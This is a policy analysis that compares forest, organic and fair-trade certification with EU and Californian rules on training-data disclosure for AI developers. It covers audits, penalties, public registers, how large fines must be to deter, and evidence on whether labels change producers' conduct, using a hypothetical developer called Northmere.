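Published audit summaries let outsiders compare an auditor's account with court records and local knowledge, which may allow them to show that the auditor overlooked a landslide, for example. FSC requires these summaries for forest audits, but generally not for the chain-of-custody audits of processors and traders, where many of the known frauds took place. Outsiders therefore have little chance of noticing that a chain-of-custody auditor overlooked an invoice.

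Insiders often know the most, but they risk their jobs by speaking. The FSC official who told Mongabay that fraud was widespread asked for anonymity for fear of reprisals. In its October 2025 statement, FSC invited people with evidence to use its formal channels and said that raising issues elsewhere "undermines the collaborative approach" on which its credibility depends. That position is strange, because so many of FSC's confirmed cases came to light through outsiders.

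For training data, Shen and colleagues expect that regulators may have to rely on complaints from data workers, vendors and consumers who know that a disclosure is wrong. A vendor would know that it never sold Northmere an archive, and a former engineer might remember where the books described as licensed came from. But confidentiality clauses could stop both from speaking. A scheme could require developers' contracts to allow reports to the scheme owner and regulators, and could prohibit retaliation against people who make them.

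### Suspension, expulsion and prison

Certification schemes mostly use mild penalties. Kloosterman's *Almost 600 organic certifications suspended in FY 2019* (2020) reports that the American organic programme and its certifiers began 595 suspensions that fiscal year but revoked only 14 certificates. Prosecution is rarer still. *National Organic Program* (2022), in The Packer, a trade paper for fruit and vegetable growers, reports that 19% of 470 open cases concerned fraud but that the programme had referred only 1% for criminal investigation.

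| Penalty | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement | The company accepts conditions, such as extra inspections | It may break them |
| Suspension | The company loses its certificate until it corrects the problem | It keeps its earlier profits |
| Blocking | FSC expels the company and bars it from returning for a set period | Its owners can use another company |
| Civil penalty | The company pays a fine | The fine may be much smaller than the profit |
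| Forfeiture | A court takes the proceeds of a crime | The money may already be gone |
| Prison | A court jails the people responsible | Prosecutors need strong evidence against individuals |

Mild penalties make sense for honest mistakes, which aren't worth the time a court case would take. USDA's *Settlement Agreements 2025* (2025), for example, includes a settlement with Palace Foods, a Pennsylvania company that agreed to answer its certifier's requests on time, undergo a full inspection and sell nothing as organic until it regained its certificate.

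Civil penalties do much less to deter a large, deliberate fraud, for which the penalties that matter are forfeiture and prison. The organic programme imposed just over $845,000 in civil penalties nationwide in fiscal 2025. Randy Constant, the Missouri farmer, sold about $18 million of grain in an average year of his fraud, so that total was about 5% of his average annual sales.

Expulsion can hurt a company badly if its customers insist on the label. BrandSpurNG's *FSC blocks An Viet Phat Energy for making false claims* (2022), a reprint of FSC's announcement, explains that An Viet Phat lost its trademark licence and could not seek a new certificate during the block. But FSC let the company back more than two years early, which must have weakened the deterrent for others.

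An expelled company may not even need permission to return. If its owners can register a new company for a few hundred euros and use the same factory, expulsion means little more than paperwork and a delay. In the South Dakota grain case, the people behind a decertified business carried on through new brokerage firms. Earthsight searched FSC's certificate database and found that mills run by High Hope Arser, a Chinese plywood company, had regained certificates in 2024 and 2025 through its subsidiaries. A subsidiary's certificate may be legitimate if the block has ended or did not cover it, but a buyer who searched only for the parent company's name would miss the connection.

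FSC now checks organisations' backgrounds before they join and excludes those involved in destructive activities. Such a check can stop the people behind an excluded company from rejoining through a new one only if it covers owners, directors, addresses and equipment, because a new company has no record of its own.

Northmere could not easily disappear and return under another name, since it would need its data centres, engineers and customers, but a small data broker could do so in a week. A data scheme should therefore register the people who own and run each broker, and apply any expulsion to their other companies. Northmere, however, can simply give up the label if it is voluntary and few customers ask for it.

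### What happened to American nutrition labels

Supporters of data transparency often compare it to the nutrition label on food. Shen and colleagues looked at how well that label works. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of randomly sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, later stopped checking them by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels.

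The 48% figure is old and covers only two vitamins. Some of the errors were probably innocent, because vitamin levels vary between batches and fall during storage. Injunctions are also only one way to enforce a rule. But many labels were wrong even though a laboratory can measure the vitamins in a packet of cereal fairly cheaply. Nobody can measure the share of licensed text in a finished model. The food agencies also employ many scientists, while the agencies that would check training-data disclosures have few AI experts.

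Private lawsuits have filled only part of the gap. Under US federal law, competitors can sue over a misleading food label but consumers cannot. In 2014 the Supreme Court allowed the juice company POM Wonderful to sue Coca-Cola over how it presented a drink's pomegranate content, but a jury later found for Coca-Cola. The Federal Trade Commission had meanwhile challenged POM's own health claims. Consumer groups have sued under state laws, but these cases are expensive and have done little to make labels more accurate. An AI developer would be poorly placed to challenge a rival's claims about training data, because it has no more access to that data than anyone else and might not want to invite questions about its own.

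### European enforcement

The AI Office can enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models more forcefully than American agencies have policed food labels. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

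The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received requests, which covered safety, security and copyright (Mills, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, 2026). The copyright requests focused on companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the Office and had not published training-data summaries (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026).

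A developer that gives a misleading answer to such a request also risks a fine. These requests matter for training data because the Office can ask precise questions and demand supporting documents where a public summary is vague.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman, asked about incidents with OpenAI's agents, said the EU could withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It is hard to imagine the Commission recalling a popular model over a missing summary, so a fine is the more realistic threat.

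The Office can't penalise developers for not providing summaries of older models until the extra time runs out on 2 August 2027, no matter how many people use those models.

The Office has also set up ways for outsiders to report problems. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, describes separate complaint channels for the public and for companies that build on someone else's model, as well as a confidential tool for whistleblowers who work with AI developers. These could be very useful, because the Office does not intend to check whether particular works were in a developer's training data. If Northmere left a pirated library out of its summary, the Office would probably learn of it from an engineer.

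### Californian enforcement

California's AB 2013 sets no penalty and names no agency to enforce it. *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal, 2026) discusses the state's Unfair Competition Law as a possible way to enforce it. Under that law, the attorney general can sue for up to $2,500 per violation.

The total penalty would depend heavily on how a court counted violations. If Northmere published no summary, the maximum would be $2,500 if the court counted one violation, and $2.5 billion if it counted one for each of a million Californian users. A company can't plan sensibly around a range that wide, and the state would need to spend heavily on a case to find out how a court would count.

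Private parties can sue too, but only if they lost money because of the missing or false disclosure. An illustrator would have to show that Northmere's failure to disclose its use of her drawings, rather than the use itself, cost her money. Even if she won, she could get only a court order or the return of money, so she would usually do better to sue for copyright infringement.

Shen and colleagues point out that developers have a reason to break the disclosure law, because publishing an honest summary of their training data may help a copyright owner win a large claim, while failing to publish one risks a much smaller penalty. They recommend that lawmakers give one agency clear responsibility and enough money, and scale penalties to the size of the violation.

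### The missing register

The EU has a standard form for training-data summaries but no central place to publish them. Maynard found them in five formats. Google put its summary in a transparency report, OpenAI and Meta published fillable PDFs, Microsoft used a text file, Apertus stored a PDF with its model, and Hugging Face built an interactive web page.

A buyer who can't find an organic farm in the American database can reasonably conclude that it has no certificate. But if a summary is missing from Maynard's collection, the developer may have broken the law, may have until 2027 to comply, or may have published the summary somewhere he did not look. Outsiders can't file useful complaints unless they can tell which of these is the case.

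Website owners lose the most from the lack of a public register. The AI Office contacted about 30 companies. A photographer who wanted to know which of them had listed her website would have to find each company's summary and search its list of domains. With a register, she could search all the lists at once. Researchers could also see whether developers changed their answers from one model to the next.

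Developers can also replace a summary on their own websites without leaving the old one online. A register could keep every version with its date, so a publisher could see what Northmere had claimed at the time the publisher decided whether to sue. It could also record whether a summary was on time, late or under investigation.

California already runs a similar register for data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. They must register and pay an annual fee, which funds the registry, and the state's privacy agency has taken action against brokers that did not. A register of AI models would be much smaller and cheaper to run. It would make missing summaries obvious, though it would not ensure that the published ones were accurate.

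### Public disclosure or confidential filing

Developers would disclose more to a regulator than to the public, because a confidential filing wouldn't reveal their sources to competitors or to people suing them. Confidential filing would also answer much of xAI's objection to AB 2013. But outsiders find many false claims, and they couldn't check a confidential filing. If only a few officials can read Northmere's list of licensors, the publisher that never signed a contract won't know it is listed.

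Some information can be public while the rest goes to the regulator:

| Information | In the public register | In the confidential filing |
|---|---|---|
| Northmere's three claims | Full wording, with the name of the executive who signed them | The supporting evidence |
| Quantities | A range for each type of source | Exact distinct and processed tokens |
| Licensors | An answer to any publisher that asks whether it is listed | All names and contracts |
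| Excluded websites | The full list of 3,000 | Records of the searches for copies |
| Training run | A fingerprint of the signed record | The record itself |

The third row addresses the problem of the hidden list. A publisher could prove its identity and ask whether Northmere had named it, without learning who else was on the list. The regulator could also ask every licensor to confirm its contract. Because Northmere would publish a fingerprint of its training record, it could not later give the regulator a different version undetected.

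The arrangement still depends on the regulator having enough staff to read what it receives. Shen and colleagues suggest that, where public resources are limited, policy should help journalists, researchers and other intermediaries analyse disclosures. Approved researchers could examine the confidential filings under strict rules, although developers would understandably worry about leaks.

### How large a fine has to be

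A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds the gain from lying. Suppose Northmere could gain €100 million by leaving a pirated library out of its EU summary, and the AI Office would catch it one time in ten. The fine would have to exceed €1 billion to deter it. If Northmere's annual turnover is €20 billion, the maximum fine, 3% of turnover, would be €600 million. The expected fine would then be €60 million, which is less than the €100 million gain.

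| Chance of getting caught | Fine needed to deter | Expected cost of a €600 million fine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | More than €2 billion | €30 million |
| 1 in 10 | More than €1 billion | €60 million |
| 1 in 6 | More than €600 million | €100 million |
| 1 in 3 | More than €300 million | €200 million |

The maximum fine would therefore deter Northmere only if the Office caught more than one such lie in six. Nobody knows what share it would catch. The Malaysian Insight's *Who is accountable for corporate fraud?* cites a 2017 American study finding that only one in three frauds at public companies is detected. At that rate, €600 million would be more than enough. But public companies have financial auditors and investors who study their accounts, while almost nobody outside a developer can currently study its training data.

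The sum leaves out some costs Northmere might face if caught, such as losing customers, facing copyright claims and having to retrain its model. If it had to give up the €100 million as well as pay the fine, a fine above €900 million would be enough. But regulators seldom impose the maximum. If the Office typically fined developers a tenth of the maximum, Northmere would pay €60 million and still profit, even if it were certain to get caught.

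Small companies present a similar problem. Fines are limited to €15 million for any developer with a turnover below €500 million. If one of them could gain €10 million from a false claim, the Office would need a better than two-in-three chance of catching it to deter the claim.

Raising the chance of detection is usually better than raising the maximum fine. If whistleblowers, random audits and a public register together raised that chance from one in ten to one in four, the fine needed would fall from €1 billion to €400 million, which the law already allows. When detection is poor, very large fines also fall on the few developers who happen to be caught, and may frighten honest developers into writing claims too vague to be false. A scheme can reduce that risk by treating mistakes that developers report themselves much more leniently than mistakes that others discover, and by penalising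 evasive answers as well as false ones.

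## Whether certification changes what producers do

Audits and penalties can make a label accurate, but the label may describe what the producer would have done anyway. If a certifier approves a forest whose owner has never cleared any land and has no plans to, the label is accurate, but certification has not prevented any clearing. To find out whether a scheme changes conduct, researchers have to estimate what certified producers would have done without it.

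Even if certification doesn't change how producers behave, it can help buyers find those who already behave well, and the extra sales may keep some of those producers from lowering their standards later. But FSC also promises to protect forests, and Fairtrade to reduce poverty, and accurate labels are not evidence that they achieve these goals.

### Selection

Producers who already meet most of a standard can get certified cheaply, so they are often the first to do so. Suppose 20 of 100 forests lose 0.1% of their trees a year and the other 80 lose 0.5%. If the owners of those 20 join a certification scheme, certified forests will lose trees at a fifth of the rate of the others, even though no owner has changed anything.

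Certified and uncertified forests can differ greatly before certification. *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2015) found that Mexican forests with an FSC certificate at some point averaged about 19,200 hectares, compared with 3,200 for those that never had one. Early promoters of FSC in Mexico had concentrated on forests that were already well managed.

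Researchers use two main corrections. In matching, they compare each certified producer with uncertified ones that are similar in size, location and other recorded traits. In a fixed-effects comparison, they follow each producer over time and check whether its results changed more after certification than those of other producers in the same years. Matching can't account for qualities nobody recorded, such as a manager's attitude. A fixed-effects comparison accounts for qualities that stay constant, but not for changes that coincide with certification, such as a new manager who applies for a certificate and stops illegal clearing in the same year.

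Selection can also make a scheme look worse than it is. Dragusanu, Montero and Nunn interviewed coffee cooperatives in Costa Rica for *The Effects of Fair Trade Certification* (2022). The most common account was that producers turned to fair trade only when they struggled to sell their coffee otherwise.

### FSC and deforestation

Blackman and colleagues combined both corrections. They used satellite images to measure annual clearing in each forest from 2001 to 2012, and matched 64 certified forests with similar uncertified ones in the same region. They found that certification had no detectable effect on deforestation, whether they looked at all certified years, only the first five, or northern and southern Mexico separately.

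Certification may still have had an effect. The matched forests lost only about 0.11% of their area a year, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a reduction of roughly a quarter. Satellite images of clearing also miss much of what FSC regulates, such as workers' safety and relations with local communities.

Results elsewhere are mixed. Blackman and colleagues cite a study of Kalimantan, in Indonesian Borneo, where certification reduced deforestation but left more small holes in the forest. Studies in Peru and Cameroon found no effect on deforestation. Studies that did not control for selection bias generally reached more favourable conclusions.

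In one of the more encouraging results, Rana and Sills (2024) found in *Inviting oversight* that certification made deforestation less likely in the Brazilian Amazon. Using data from 2001 to 2019, they compared certified forest in two states with matched patches of other forest set aside for sustainable logging, and corrected for systematic differences between them. The result did not hold equally well in every region. They conclude that certification can help most where governments are weak and the pressure to clear land is high.

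That could partly explain the Mexican result, since certification can't prevent much clearing where little would happen anyway. But Blackman and colleagues also found no effect in southern Mexico, where clearing was several times faster than in the north. Their sample included only 19 certified forests there, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### Free entry and the coffee premium

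Fairtrade tries to raise farmers' incomes directly, through a minimum price and a premium. De Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet (2015), in *Fair Trade and Free Entry*, tested whether the money reached them, using records from a large association of Guatemalan coffee cooperatives from 1997 to 2009. The association sometimes sold part of a delivery as fair trade and the rest as ordinary coffee in the same month, so the researchers could compare the prices of identical beans.

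When world prices collapsed in the early 2000s, fair-trade coffee sold for about 60 cents a pound more. But the association, whose coffee was all certified, found fair-trade buyers for only 13% of it at the worst point of the crisis, and never for more than 28%. Any cooperative that met the standard could join, and nobody limited the total. The benefit to a farmer therefore depends on three things:

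net gain per certified pound = share sold as fair trade × extra price − cost of certification

Suppose the fair-trade premium is 10 cents and certification costs 3 cents. A cooperative gains from joining if it can sell more than 30% of its coffee as fair trade. New cooperatives will keep joining and taking a share of the sales until that figure falls to 30% and the gain disappears. Raising the premium doesn't solve the problem, because it attracts more entrants.

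Without fair trade, the association's average price would have been about 111 cents a pound. It received 115, and would have received 135 if it had sold everything on fair-trade terms, so growers got about a sixth of the possible gain before paying for certification. The association's average net gain was 2.5 cents a pound over the whole period, and it lost 1.2 cents a pound from 2005 to 2009. De Janvry and colleagues estimate the benefit to a typical grower at $20 to $50 a year. The evidence comes from one association, but it shows that a scheme can disappoint farmers even when buyers pay the correct price and every label is true.

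Costa Rica's results are similar. Dragusanu and colleagues followed every coffee mill in the country from 1999 to 2014. They used changes in the gap between the fair-trade and market prices to separate the scheme's effect from selection. When the gap widened by 1 cent, certified mills' average price rose by only 0.11 cents, which implies that they sold about 11% of their eligible coffee as fair trade. Certified mills were still less likely than other mills to go out of business.

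The researchers then used household surveys to see who gained. In areas with an average amount of fair-trade certification, farm owners' incomes were 2.2% higher than they would have been with none. Intermediaries, who transport, store and sell the coffee, lost 2.6%. Because intermediaries earned about 40% more than farm owners, these changes made incomes in the industry more equal. But unskilled workers, who make up 61% of the people in the industry and are its poorest group, had no detectable gain. Dragusanu and colleagues measured only short-term effects, so they may have missed benefits from lasting relationships with buyers.

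### Hired workers in Ethiopia and Uganda

Workers may do badly even where farmers gain. For *Fairtrade and Labour Markets in Ethiopia and Uganda*, Cramer, Johnston and colleagues surveyed 1,700 people at twelve sites producing coffee, tea or flowers. They interviewed workers away from their workplaces and deliberately included seasonal workers in temporary shelters, whom official lists often omit.

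In Ethiopia, daily wages in areas with Fairtrade producers were less than 70% of those in other areas, for both coffee and flowers. Wages for Ugandan tea workers were also generally lower in Fairtrade areas. Average pay for Ugandan coffee workers was about the same in both, but lower in Fairtrade areas after adjusting for differences between workers and employers. Coffee employers in Uganda's Fairtrade areas also offered fewer days of work, 68 a year compared with 91 elsewhere.

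The standard may partly explain this. Fairtrade wrote its rules for small farmers on the assumption that families did most of the work, and the rules historically did not cover the wages of hired workers. But many of these farmers hired workers, who were often poorer than the farmers themselves.

The study can't show that Fairtrade lowered wages, because it had only a few sites for each crop and the sites differed in soil, roads and other available jobs. Cramer and colleagues say their statistical analysis was not meant to establish causes. Still, these wages are hard to reconcile with the claim that Fairtrade helps the poorest.

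### What the reviews find

Oya, Schaefer and Skalidou (2018), in *The effectiveness of agricultural certification in developing countries*, combined the results of 43 quantitative studies that tried to correct for selection. They express each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much producers or workers normally vary:

| Outcome | Studies | Difference with certification | Statistically significant? |
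|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 4 | +0.28 | Yes |
| Income from the certified crop | 10 | +0.22 | Yes |
| Total household income | 8 | +0.13 | No |
| Yield | 5 | −0.42 | No |
| Wages | 8 | −0.26 | Yes |
| School attendance | 5 | +0.12 | Yes |

Certification seems to help most with what it affects directly. A farmer may get a better price for her coffee, but coffee may be only a small part of her household's income. Without the four studies by Cramer's team, there is no clear effect on wages. Oya and colleagues rated only one of the ten studies of crop income as having a low risk of bias.

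Newer reviews are somewhat more favourable. *Do smallholder farmers benefit from sustainability standards?* (Meemken, 2020) combined 97 studies and found that certified farmers received 20–30% higher prices. D'Annolfo and Demaria (2026) reviewed 26 studies from Ghana and Vietnam and found that standards can raise farmers' incomes, improve their skills and connect them better to buyers.

Supporters of the schemes can reasonably point to these gains, and to the forests in Brazil and Kalimantan. Even small benefits add up, because third-party schemes certify about 45% of the world's coffee and 47% of its cocoa, according to the Accountability Framework initiative. But the evidence that certification raises prices is much stronger than the evidence that it reduces poverty.

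### Competing labels

Companies that find a standard too strict can start their own. After environmental groups helped found FSC, the American Forest & Paper Association, a trade group, launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in the mid-1990s. European forest owners' organisations founded the scheme now called PEFC in 1999. PEFC recognises national schemes, including SFI, and covers considerably more forest than FSC.

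A laxer label can undermine a stricter one if buyers can't tell them apart. Suppose buyers pay 5 euros more per cubic metre for wood with any green label, and most owners would spend 8 euros per cubic metre to meet the strict standard but only 2 to meet the lax one. Most owners will choose the lax label. The strict scheme will keep only those who could join cheaply because they already met most of its requirements, so it will change very little of what producers do. Companies can also threaten to move to the rival when the stricter scheme proposes expensive rules, such as compulsory volume tracking.

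Competition sometimes makes certification schemes stricter. SFI at first relied on companies' own reports, but later added independent audits and separated from the trade association. A stricter reputation doesn't guarantee better results, though. Blackman and colleagues cite a Swedish study in which neither FSC nor PEFC reduced breaches of the rules that protect ecologically valuable forest.

It can even be unclear which label is laxer. The American fair-trade organisation left the international system at the end of 2011 and chose to certify large coffee plantations as well as small farmers. Cramer and colleagues found that large coffee farms in Ethiopia paid higher wages than small ones, so certifying plantations may not be a lower standard.

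Organic farming has partly avoided the problem because American law reserves the word "organic" for products that meet the federal standard. No comparable law defines "ethically trained". Developers that rely on fair use can't meet Fairly Trained's consent standard, but they could start a "responsible data" label that required only that they respect robots.txt, and Northmere would qualify for it without changing anything.

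### Whether buyers pay more for attested models

Coffee drinkers have shown they will pay extra for fair trade, but there is little comparable evidence that buyers will pay extra for certified AI models. The best available sign is the membership of Fairly Trained, which is almost entirely music and sound companies and includes no frontier developer.

This pattern suggests that legal risk matters more than ethics. An advertising agency that uses a generated song could face a copyright claim, so a licensed music model offers it some protection. Someone who asks a chatbot to debug code has much less reason to care whether its training data was licensed.

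Selection effects are also likely to be strong. The companies that Fairly Trained certified at its launch must have chosen their training data before they could use the label, so their certificates may be accurate without being evidence that the label persuaded anyone to buy a licence. To measure the label's effect, a scheme would have to record each developer's share of licensed training data before the developer joined, then compare later changes with those at similar developers that didn't join. Even a good comparison would leave a lot of doubt, because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

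### Whether licensing income reaches creators

A licensing label could raise publishers' incomes without helping writers, much as fair trade helped farm owners in Costa Rica but not coffee pickers. Fairly Trained expects consent to bring bargaining power, but that power belongs to whoever signs the contract. Reddit, for example, told investors in 2024 that its data-licensing contracts were worth $203 million in total, and the people who wrote the posts are not parties to them.

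The amounts per work may also be very small. At Northmere's rate of 10 euros per million tokens processed, a novel of 100,000 words earns about 1.33 euros each time the model processes it. If Northmere processes it twice and the publisher passes on half, the novelist receives 1.33 euros. A publisher of 100,000 such novels receives about 267,000 euros before paying its authors, so it has a much stronger reason to sign than the novelist does.

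Free entry could reduce even the publishers' gains. Suppose 1,000 publishers each pay 3,000 euros to have their archives certified as properly licensed, and developers buy access to 100 of them for 30,000 euros each. Together, the publishers receive 3 million euros and pay certifiers the same amount. Data is particularly vulnerable to this because the 100 successful publishers can sell the same archives to every new developer, whereas a coffee cooperative can sell only as much as it grows. If certifiers charged only after a sale, the other 900 publishers would owe no fee.

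A scheme that claims to help creators should trace payments beyond the first contract. An auditor could ask Northmere what it paid and a sample of authors what they received.

### Whether small licensed models influence frontier developers

Small licensed models could put pressure on frontier developers by winning their customers. They could also show courts and legislators that developers can build useful models without scraping. The second effect may matter more at first, because a customer who needs a frontier model can't easily replace it with a small one.

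But Northmere could satisfy the customers who care without changing its main model. If they account for 2% of its 20-billion-euro turnover, they bring in 400 million euros a year. Northmere could train a small model for them on the licensed text it already has, and keep using as much unlicensed text as before elsewhere. The small model's label would be true, and the customers might believe they had changed Northmere's conduct.

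The Accountability Framework initiative recommends that companies buying certified goods also work to improve their suppliers' operations as a whole. A data scheme could similarly require a developer that labels one model to report what share of the training data across all its models is licensed. Customers could then see whether that share was rising.

### Linked attestations and the decisions they omit

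The computer scientist Nick Vincent argued in April 2026 that a broader set of attestations could create a better market for data. He proposes four kinds of record, which would state who contributed to a model's training data, who evaluated the model, which model produced a particular answer, and who used a model to make something else, such as an app. Because the records would link to one another, a patient could trace a chatbot's medical advice back to the doctors who tested the model and the textbooks it was trained on.

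The economic argument is that a genuine relationship is harder to copy than text. If Northmere licenses a medical textbook, a rival could scrape the same words but could not truthfully say that the publisher had agreed. The publisher could charge for that assurance if hospitals or insurers wanted it, even if the book were free to read. Vincent expects authors to bargain through collectives because one person's text has very little measurable effect on a model. He thinks the market could grow out of model evaluation, which already attracts more money and attention than data documentation.

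Vincent accepts that buyers may not care, in which case the idea would depend on regulators, insurers and government purchasing rules. He also expects developers to game whatever the records measure, for instance by adding doctors' social media posts to claim more "medical" text. The coffee studies suggest that if anyone can register as a contributor, new entrants may compete away the extra income. A doctors' collective could avoid this by limiting its membership, but that would exclude other people whose writing was just as useful.

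Orr objects that lists of data leave out the developer's reasons, which Orr argues determine whose interests the data serves. Developers build datasets through trial and error, then describe the process as a tidy series of steps. Readers can't see that someone could have decided differently, so they can't challenge the decision. Linked records would have the same gap, since they could prove that a textbook was in the training data without listing the books a filter had removed.

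Cramer and colleagues report that a Ugandan tea cooperative spent Fairtrade money on improved toilets and a health clinic. But only senior managers could use the modern toilets, and temporary tea pickers had to pay at the clinic. An auditor who checked only that the cooperative had built both would have found nothing wrong, because an accurate list of facilities doesn't show who can use them or who has to pay.

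A scheme meant to change what producers do should therefore record important decisions as well as what the data contains. When Northmere sets the threshold for its quality filter, for example, it could note who decided, what alternatives they tested, and how much text each alternative would remove in each language. Northmere could still give misleading reasons, but if it published a fingerprint of the notes before training, it could not rewrite them after a complaint without detection.
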